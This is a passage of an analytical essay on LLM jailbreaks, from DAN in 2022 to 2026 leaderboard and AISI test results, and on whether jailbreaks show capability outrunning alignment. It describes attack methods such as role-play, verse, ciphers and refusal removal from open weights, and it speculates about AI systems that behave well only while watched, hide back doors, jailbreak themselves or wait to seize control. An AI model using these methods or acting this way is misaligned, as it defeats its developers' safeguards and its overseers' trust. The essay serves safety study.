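A company can check who holds an account and what they have asked before, which helps when a model has no way to verify that someone is a locksmith. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports training the model to refuse more kinds of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also planned to offer GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer hacking refusals to a small group of separately approved customers. Both policies reduce the need for one rule that suits everyone, though an honest user with a suspicious history will get more refusals.

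Account records can also reveal attacks that aren't apparent from any single message. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes the company's investigations into coordinated attempts to copy its models' abilities, as well as new training and classifiers. In an internal test, the share of attempts that recovered a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra and its original safeguards to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra and its updated safeguards. These attacks try to extract reasoning rather than forbidden answers, so the result doesn't mean that jailbreaks have become equally rare.

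Banning an account does little if the attacker can open another. Anthropic has barred users in China, but Gleave said that everyone he knew there had a Claude account. He proposed a minimum deposit. If a company bans an account after 50 failed jailbreaks, an attacker who needs 1,500 attempts would go through 30 accounts, which would cost $150 at $5 each but $3,000 with a $100 deposit. The deposit would also keep out some honest people who couldn't afford it.

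### Whether copied prompts still work

Companies use these safeguards together, so outside testers usually measure the combined result. For FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organization tested four leading models with about 1,500 combinations of known techniques, most of them public. It did not adjust the attacks in response to the models' answers. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it got detailed, relevant answers to at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. FAR.AI then estimated what it would cost an attacker with the same software to find one:

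| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | Hundreds | $24 for hacking; $58 for one that worked in every field |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Hundreds | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None | Probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None | Probably over $14,000 |

Some of the successful attacks used material that anyone could find with a search engine in about 15 minutes. But the prices don't apply to a complete beginner, who wouldn't have FAR.AI's software for combining and testing prompts. Once someone posted a working combination, though, a beginner could copy it, as people copied DAN.

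The results support the claim that copying public jailbreaks no longer works on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for requests about weapons and hacking. They don't rule out rare successes, and FAR.AI calls its results "a floor, not a clean bill of health". If each model faced 1,500 randomly chosen combinations and none worked, up to about one in 500 could still work, at 95% confidence.

The leaderboard also leaves out most of what people asked for in 2022, such as rude poems, fake news and instructions for hotwiring a car. Companies have less reason to use strict classifiers on these subjects. Requests written as verse still got past many models' refusals in 2025, so it is too early to say that casual users can no longer get past refusals in general.

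In FAR.AI's tests, the models refused almost every request that stated its malicious purpose openly. But once the testers added a jailbreak, the models answered such requests almost as readily as those with a disguised purpose. As in Chen and colleagues' March 2023 test of GPT-3.5, a high refusal rate on openly harmful requests was still a poor guide to how well a model resisted jailbreaks.

### How long experts need

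AISI's testers adapt their attacks as they go, and by December 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards, whereas some earlier jailbreaks had made models much less competent. According to Cognitive Revolution, one study found accuracy losses of up to 92%, while later work at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer models.

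AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, measuring how long an expert needed to get each one to answer forbidden questions about biological misuse at a high rate. The expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

The factor of 40 is inexact because it compares only two systems, and the expert broke the earlier one with a publicly known weakness. The 10 minutes don't include the time somebody else had spent discovering that weakness, while the later system required a new attack. The comparison still suggests that the later system resisted publicly available attacks, and AISI expected a beginner to need far longer than its expert.

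On Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break the best systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. FAR.AI's own test found no universal jailbreak in either company's model, but this is consistent with the estimate because the test excluded attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Since both results come from FAR.AI, neither independently confirms the other.

Hours of work also measure only the search. Once found, a jailbreak can be used repeatedly until the developer patches it. Suppose an attacker starts looking for the next jailbreak as soon as a patch arrives. The share of the time in which the attacker has a working one is then

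time until the patch / (time until the patch + time to find the next jailbreak)

If finding a jailbreak takes one day and patching it takes 30, the attacker has a working jailbreak 97% of the time. If finding it takes three weeks and patching it takes two days, the share falls to about 9%. In this simple model, halving the time to a patch reduces the share by the same amount as doubling the time to a jailbreak. AISI's reasons for the recent progress include faster discovery and repair, safety training, and real-time monitoring.

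A useful measure should also include what the attacker gains. The Frontier Model Forum's November 2026 draft scale for rating jailbreaks separately scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how widely it works, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the gain in capability counts most. By that standard, a jailbreak that takes a month to find but offers nothing new is less serious than an easy one that helps with a major attack.

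### Whether anyone still succeeds

AISI's record contradicts the claim that no one succeeds in getting past refusals, at least for the systems it tested up to late 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in 2026 AISI's experts also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks with many steps.

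There is less independent evidence about the newest models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, tested the models with their hacking safeguards turned off. Both completed AISI's hardest simulated attack on a computer network. This shows what the safeguards have to prevent, but doesn't measure how well they prevent it. The statement in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 came from Anthropic itself.

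Inexperience therefore explains part of what happened in 2022. Walker wrote the first DAN prompt in about an hour and a half, and a prompt that simple would probably not get the best systems of 2026 to answer questions about biological weapons. But experts kept finding jailbreaks after developers had added years of training and several layers of classifiers, as one would expect if trained refusals make forbidden answers rarer but not impossible.

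Greater capability alone hasn't solved the problem either. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The effort a developer had put into safeguards seemed to matter much more.

### Why biology has the strongest defences

AISI found it much easier to jailbreak systems for requests outside biological misuse, and some of those requests needed no jailbreak. FAR.AI found a similar gap within Grok and Gemini, which were notably robust on biology but much weaker on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives.

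Gleave thought this was partly because companies had started with biology, and a new safeguard takes about a year to become reliable enough for public use. It is also easier to decide which biological requests to block. Chemical requests are harder to sort because the weapons' names appear in international treaties and the knowledge needed to make them overlaps with ordinary industry. Hacking is harder still, because malicious code can look much like legitimate system software and programmers are valuable customers. A filter broad enough to block some harmless questions about sake inconveniences few people, but an equally broad one would make a coding assistant much less useful.

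Developers also disagree about which jailbreaks deserve fixing, so an attacker can target a company that gives them less priority. Gleave said that one company had dismissed as "not on our roadmap" a universal jailbreak that his team considered severe, while another had given the same kind of result its highest priority.

### Open-weight models

Defences outside a model work only while its developer controls the computer it runs on. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off its classifiers and cheaply remove its trained refusals. No one can ban them from using it, and the developer can't patch their copy, so a jailbreak that works on it once will keep working.

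FAR.AI has tested every leading open-weight release and, according to Cognitive Revolution, has never needed more than a few hours to break one. For these models, the evidence doesn't support the claim that experts need much longer than before to break them. FAR.AI left open-weight models off the first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them.

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing certain texts from its training data. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, its open-weight release. AISI describes early evidence that filtering can block harmful abilities while keeping useful ones, but considers it unclear how precisely this works in practice. Gleave thought few companies filter because it means interfering with the most expensive stage of training.

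In December 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Strong refusals on a closed model can therefore delay wide access to a dangerous ability, even if they can't prevent it. AISI calls this delay an adaptation buffer, during which hospitals can repair their software and governments can prepare for attacks.

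## Does the episode show capability outrunning alignment?

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designer wants. Soon after the launch, several writers who feared the long-term dangers of AI took the jailbreaks as a sign that companies were building abilities faster than they were learning to control them. Their argument has four premises:

1. ChatGPT was a sudden jump in what AI could do.
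2. Its refusals failed because safety training reached less far than ability did.
3. OpenAI tried to prevent this and could not.
4. Failure at such an easy task foretells failure with stronger systems, when mistakes will cost far more.

Some commentators came close to saying that capability had outrun alignment, though nobody put it in quite those terms. Zvi Mowshowitz opened *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* with a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky thought OpenAI had believed in its precautions but had nobody on staff as inventive at breaking things as the whole internet. Mowshowitz thought the episode showed "the full futility of this type of approach", because "no amount of output tuning will take that capability away". The blogger Scott Alexander concluded that the world's leading AI companies did not know how to control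 their AIs.

The most detailed answer to Yudkowsky was a reply on the internet forum LessWrong, apparently by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF. Christiano himself puts the risk of an irreversible catastrophe from AI at 10–20%. He and OpenAI's staff agreed with the critics that ChatGPT's refusals often failed, but disagreed with them about why the refusals failed and what the failures meant.

### A jump in ability or in exposure

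Capability outran alignment only if it improved faster. The launch is poor evidence about how fast either improved, because Schulman thought the model's ability had barely changed, while the number of people probing it had grown from a few testers to a million within five days.

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that GPT-3 was already good enough for many of ChatGPT's later uses, such as homework essays. Their tendency to repeat offensive stereotypes kept such models from the general public. GPT-3 did this when given only the opening words "Two Muslims walked into a". RLHF largely solved that problem for people who weren't trying to cause it, which made a public chatbot possible. In this account, the advance by November 2022 was in alignment, which is almost the opposite of capability outrunning it. Leike told Heaven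 much the same, saying that OpenAI had made the system "more aligned with what humans want to do with it".

This probably understates the gain in ability. In the scam e-mail test by Kang and colleagues, raters found ChatGPT's messages far more convincing than GPT-3's. Some of that difference came from a better underlying model and some from training it to follow instructions, and the test can't separate the two. RLHF alone had not fixed the offensive output either, since InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3 unless someone told it to be respectful.

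The pessimists' best reply is to drop the word "sudden" and argue that ability had been rising since GPT-3, that nobody had built refusals to match, and that the launch let the public see a gap that already existed. This is reasonable, but a gap at one moment doesn't show that the gap was growing, which would require measuring both ability and control at least twice.

Later measurements point both ways. GPT-4 could read ciphers that GPT-3.5 couldn't, which exposed it to new attacks, but it was safer in most of the languages that Deng and colleagues tested. AISI's expert needed about 40 times as long to break one leading system's defences on biology as those of another released six months earlier. Refusals had improved there, but it is harder to say whether they had kept pace with capability, because what they protected had become more dangerous too. If the danger grew faster than the protection,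 the overall risk could still have risen.

### How far the safety training reached

The second premise, that refusal training doesn't cover everything the model can do, has the best support. In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues used it to design new attacks, many of which worked.

Yudkowsky had already suggested a cause in December 2022. To predict a large share of the text on the internet, a network has to learn general skills that draw on many parts of the network. When developers later train it not to use a skill, small corrections that apply only in familiar situations are easier to learn than removing the skill, so training probably finds those first. Someone who tries enough wordings will then find one that draws on the skill without triggering a correction. For example, a request for a poem about hotwiring a car may not trigger the correction that keeps the model from answering a plain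 question about it.

He admitted that nobody could check this at the time. Later work on open models fits it fairly well. Arditi and colleagues got harmful answers just by suppressing refusals, which could hardly have worked if training had removed the underlying knowledge.

The amounts of data also differed. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, and WebGPT, a model from before ChatGPT that looked up its answers online, on about 20,000 human comparisons. One LessWrong commenter generalized from this that safety would tend to lag behind ability, because careful human judgement is much scarcer than text.

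Alexander estimated how many corrections catching up would take, based on work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that had tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence. Redwood had to find and correct about 6,000 failures to halve the rate of new ones. If every further 6,000 corrections halved the rate again, reducing it a thousandfold would take ten halvings, or 60,000 corrections. A company like OpenAI could afford that, but the rate would never reach zero, and nobody knew whether the halving would continue.

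The objection is that in the role-play jailbreaks, the model interpreted the user's request correctly and carried it out, playing the part and supplying the answer. The conflict was between the user and OpenAI, and the model followed the user. Some optimists about AI cite jailbreaks as evidence that people can still steer these systems.

In his essay *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*, written soon after the launch, Christiano defines alignment by what the designer wants. He counts a model as misaligned if it helps users break the law against the wishes of the company that designed it. By that definition, ChatGPT playing DAN was misaligned, though it would count as very well aligned if alignment were defined by what the user wants.

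OpenAI's position is the same under either definition. It trained the model to obey users and also to refuse some of their requests, and when the two conflicted, a little role-play was often enough to make the model comply. Capability therefore outran alignment in the sense that OpenAI couldn't reliably make the model refuse, but the episode is no evidence that the model had aims of its own.

Fabrication is better evidence that alignment was lagging, because neither the user nor OpenAI wanted it. Christiano's first example of misalignment is that ChatGPT made up facts and often defended them when challenged. The LessWrong reply described this as a much bigger problem than jailbreaking, and it was Schulman's main worry before the release. Alexander also saw a conflict here between being helpful, truthful and inoffensive. If trainers penalize unhelpful answers, the model may invent more facts,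 and if they penalize offensive ones, it may avoid true statements that sound rude.

Some fabrication, however, comes from limited ability. If a model can't distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, it can't express uncertainty in the right places. Trainers also have to know the right answer themselves to reward honest uncertainty, and finding it takes a lot of work. So even this example doesn't cleanly separate alignment from capability.

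### What OpenAI expected

Yudkowsky based his claim that the jailbreaks surprised OpenAI partly on ChatGPT denying abilities it had. He assumed that the trainers had put these denials in and believed them. According to the LessWrong reply, trainers instead wrote a few demonstrations, such as one saying that the model couldn't browse the internet, and the model generalized them to everything. ChatGPT told one user that it was incapable of giving false answers, which nobody at OpenAI can have believed. Yudkowsky partly accepted this explanation and dropped the idea that OpenAI had trained in each denial separately.

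The launch post is stronger evidence that the failures didn't surprise OpenAI, because it warned that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions before anyone outside had broken the public chatbot. The LessWrong reply added that the attacks weren't hard to find, and gave three reasons why OpenAI might sensibly have released the model anyway. People could find the same information with Google, and coaxing it out of the model in verse saved them no effort. OpenAI's reputation was fairly safe if users had to go out of their way to get offensive text. A visible failure would also give researchers a target, since a rival could show that it had done better.

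Yudkowsky was not persuaded, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they had expected whatever happened. He suggested that before a release, a company write down the attacks it knows and publish a hash of each, a short code computed from the text. Nobody can work out the attack from the hash, but once the attack is public, anyone can check that the two match. A company that had done this could have shown within days which of the attacks discovered by Twitter users it had already known about.

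OpenAI published nothing of the kind, so its warning that the model would "sometimes" comply is the only prediction on record. "Sometimes" could mean one request in 100 or one in two. Leike and Agarwal said they had known about jailbreaks, but they said so three months after the launch. Agarwal was also somewhat inconsistent. In the same conversation with Heaven, she said that it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got past the refusals and that users had to try "convoluted methods". Their claim to have known is still believable, because Anthropic's staff had found role-play attacks on a similar model earlier in 2022.

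Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about what Anthropic's experience showed. The attacks the company had collected from 324 hired people did not include the role-play attack. One commenter took this as a sign that paid testers miss what the public finds in a day. Yudkowsky's critic answered that Anthropic's own staff had found the attack through informal testing. Both readings can be right, because a small team can learn that a kind of attack exists, while the public is better at finding out how bad the worst examples are.

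So OpenAI probably expected jailbreaks, though perhaps not so many so soon. The premise also assumes that it had tried hard to prevent them. Alexander thought it had put a remarkable amount of effort into stopping offensive answers. Agarwal remembered that the model had picked up refusals automatically from its training on human preferences. Leike recalled more deliberate work, including extra testing in which staff and outside groups tried to break the model. But two weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had become less likely to refuse. If Agarwal's account is more accurate, the jailbreaks of winter 2022–23 got past a modest effort by a company that also wanted fewer refusals, and they don't show that a determined effort would have failed.

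Alexander predicted that, with determined effort, chatbots might within months or years become about as secure as other computer systems, which intelligence agencies and a few obsessives can break while everyone else uses the product as intended. His forecast was very good for the best closed models' defences on weapons and hacking in 2026, but too hopeful for models such as Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI found cheap to jailbreak.

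But an expected failure doesn't necessarily help OpenAI's case. The LessWrong reply denied only that more inventive testers would have made the difference. It blamed the lack of a working strategy for building robust models, which is not reassuring. A pessimist can accept all of this and still argue that a company that releases a model knowing its safeguards will fail has shown how it will behave when more is at stake.

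### The case for learning from release

OpenAI answered that it needed the public's help to find and fix the faults. "You can't wait until your system is perfect to release it," Schulman told Heaven. Fedus thought a cycle of releasing, gathering feedback and refining would produce the most capable and best-aligned technology. In the weeks after the launch, staff went through the worst examples people had found, some viral and some reported quietly, and discussed how to fix each one. They added jailbreaks to the data for training and testing future models.

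The case for learning from release is in some tension with the claim that OpenAI had known about the jailbreaks, because prior knowledge left it less to learn. The LessWrong reply made this point against OpenAI, whose staff already understood these failures, and suggested that the company may have overstated the benefits of learning to justify releasing faster.

That suspicion is fair but incomplete. Knowing that role-play can get past refusals doesn't give a developer thousands of examples to train against. OpenAI also learned things it hadn't expected. Schulman, for example, admitted that he had underestimated how much people would probe the chatbot's politics. Some of the burden of this learning fell on the public, but early harm was small as far as anyone could tell.

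Agarwal told Heaven that the stakes in March 2023 were already much higher than six months before, though still lower than they might be a year later. This helps OpenAI's case for 2022, because it is better to learn from mistakes while they do little harm. It also means the case weakens with each more powerful release, because a company can't make a mistake first and fix it afterwards if it could do enormous damage.

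According to the LessWrong reply, if releasing ChatGPT was a bad idea, it was because the excitement it caused drew more companies into the field and sped up progress towards dangerous systems, with jailbreaks only a minor concern.

### From a hostile user to a system with unsafe aims

Alexander supposed for the sake of argument that OpenAI would fix most jailbreaks, but he thought its method would stop working once even one failure could be disastrous. An error rate of one in a million decisions would be excellent for a chatbot. If a system with that rate makes a million decisions in which any error would be disastrous, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

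He also feared an AI clever enough to behave well during training and badly afterwards. Penalizing bad answers can't correct such an AI, because it gives no bad answers while anyone is checking.

A jailbreak is a different kind of failure because the harmful purpose comes from the person who writes it. A jailbroken model resembles a bank clerk fooled by a con artist, since a clerk can be gullible and still be honest. Testing for harmful behavior that originates in the model requires observing what it does when nobody is trying to trick it.

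Leike drew a similar distinction in a 2023 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, when he was starting a project at OpenAI on controlling systems much smarter than people. He said fixing jailbreaks was the job of the teams working on the ChatGPT product. His own project was to distinguish a system that really wants to help from one that only pretends to while people are watching, even though the two would look exactly the same to an observer.

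He said "we fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale". RLHF depends on people being able to tell which of two answers is better. They mostly could with ChatGPT, because its tasks weren't very complex. But suppose a later model writes a large program and hides a back door in it. The person comparing two versions may miss the back door and reward the worse one. Training then teaches the model to avoid the mistakes people would find, when the aim was for it to avoid the mistakes it can detect itself.

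The jailbreaks worked mainly because training hadn't covered enough kinds of request, so they aren't early confirmation of this view. Any labeller can see that instructions for making napalm are forbidden, and the labellers or the reward model would have judged such answers correctly if they had seen more of them. More data can reduce that problem, but more of the same kind doesn't help when the people providing it can't judge the answers.

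Pessimists can also use this point to argue that if RLHF leaves so many holes where people can judge the answers, it will probably do worse where they can't. That follows if developers keep relying on RLHF, but Leike was proposing to change the method, for example by having an AI assistant point out possible faults, because people can confirm a fault more easily than they can find one. The inference from ChatGPT to later systems therefore depends on whether the replacement works, and the 2022 jailbreaks are not evidence about that.

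The two problems aren't entirely separate, though. Leike also listed making models impossible to jailbreak among the research challenges of his own project. One reason may be that AI systems increasingly read text written by other AI systems, so a hostile message doesn't have to come from a person. Another LessWrong commenter went further, suggesting that an AI agent with a lasting goal might find that its safety training blocks the quickest way to reach that goal and look for a way around the training, in effect jailbreaking itself. If developers train away each case they notice, they may end up selecting for agents that hide the behavior. This was speculation, but it describes how weak refusals could matter even without a hostile user.

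### What the small early harm means

The launch made some people slightly more hopeful. One LessWrong commenter reasoned that many people were finding the faults, journalists were paying attention and the worst harm so far was very small. The commenter thought that if companies released models in small steps, the first serious accident might be bad enough to prompt regulation without ruining anything more important.

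Christiano also seems to have written a reply in that discussion, agreeing that there would probably be some warning. But some safety methods might break down only when failure could already be catastrophic. A system waiting for a chance to seize control has no reason to try while it would certainly fail. The absence of harm in 2022 is therefore what we would expect from weak models, whether or not the methods would work on strong ones.

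The jailbreaks themselves have the same limitation as evidence. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that current safety methods will fail or succeed with much stronger systems. If they are going to fail, there was a 99% chance of seeing jailbreaks in 2022. If they are going to succeed, perhaps the chance was still 90%, because first versions of most products have faults. By Bayes' rule, the jailbreaks should then raise the person's estimate of failure from 50% to

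0.99 × 0.5 / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 52%

Someone who thought a company on course to succeed had only a 50% chance of releasing a chatbot with such easily broken refusals should move to about 66%. These numbers are invented, but much of the disagreement is about how likely such a company was to release a chatbot like that. Mowshowitz and Alexander thought a field in control of its technology would not have produced ChatGPT's failures, while OpenAI's staff thought any early product would have had them.

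Success in preventing jailbreaks calls for the same caution. Another contributor guessed that making models robust to jailbreaks would be easier than stopping them from making things up, and hoped that nobody would conclude from such success that aligning much smarter systems would be as easy. Anyone who dismisses the 2022 jailbreaks because a hostile user caused them can't then treat the stronger refusals of 2026 as evidence that models have safe aims.

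### Safety outside the model

Narayanan and colleagues reject the question of whether RLHF can stop skilled attackers, which both camps take seriously. They call alignment training "pointless against adversaries who can write code or have even a small budget", because a government can train its own model and a scammer can pay someone to strip the refusals from an open one. They argue that society therefore has to prepare for models without refusals by protecting what attackers would target, such as social media and vulnerable software. They see no reason to panic when skilled attackers get past RLHF, because they think it was never a suitable defence against them.

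Narayanan and colleagues think it works well for everyone else. It protects ordinary users from accidental harm and makes casual misuse harder. Most people use a finished product rather than installing and modifying a model at home, so the company can watch for suspicious messages and block accounts. The researchers compare this to moderating social media posts, where a single failure usually does little damage. They would not extend the comparison to a chatbot that can read a user's e-mail, where one successful prompt injection could expose private data.

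This fits the jailbreaks of 2022 better than Mowshowitz's "full futility" does. Output training did not remove the model's abilities, but it made misuse take more effort. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, in which one early version relied on its classifiers to refuse, also support the idea that safety can't depend on training alone.

Two parts of the argument are weaker. A well-funded attacker can train a model, but it may not be as good as the leading companies' models, and the lag that AISI estimated for open models gives defenders some time to prepare. Narayanan and colleagues also dismiss the fear of a rogue AI because people using AI will be just as capable, so the world will have to defend itself against those people first. But a system that goes wrong inside a leading company might be several months ahead of anything outsiders have, and it would start with access to that company's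 computers.

### Evidence that would separate the views

To test whether capability is outrunning alignment, researchers would need to give experts the same number of hours to break each successive model, and weigh the results against the damage a successful jailbreak could do. AISI's comparison of two systems is a start. If the hours needed to break a model rose steadily across many subjects and developers, that would count against the pessimists. A rise only where companies had added classifiers would support Narayanan and colleagues' view.

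If Yudkowsky's explanation is right, a model trained against some kinds of attack will remain vulnerable to others. Developers could test this by keeping whole families of attacks out of the training data and trying them afterwards. Leike insisted on the same separation between training and testing, because a model that has trained on the test will pass it without being any safer. Agarwal said that OpenAI added jailbreaks to both its training and testing data, which leaves open whether it kept the two sets separate.

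Sealed predictions, written before a release and opened afterward, would settle future arguments about what a company expected. They would take almost no effort to write, and would be most convincing if they included how often each attack would work, since a vague prediction is hard to get wrong.

The hardest question to test is whether jailbreaks foretell anything about stronger systems. One could compare many models to see whether those that resist hostile users also behave better when nobody is attacking them. In the discussion under his essay, Christiano said he would first ask whether a model could take over if it tried. If it might, he would check whether it ever switched abruptly to new kinds of reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way its trainers didn't intend. If models that resist jailbreaks do this just as often as the others, jailbreak resistance is a poor guide to a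 system's aims. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents is more direct evidence about those aims than anything DAN wrote.
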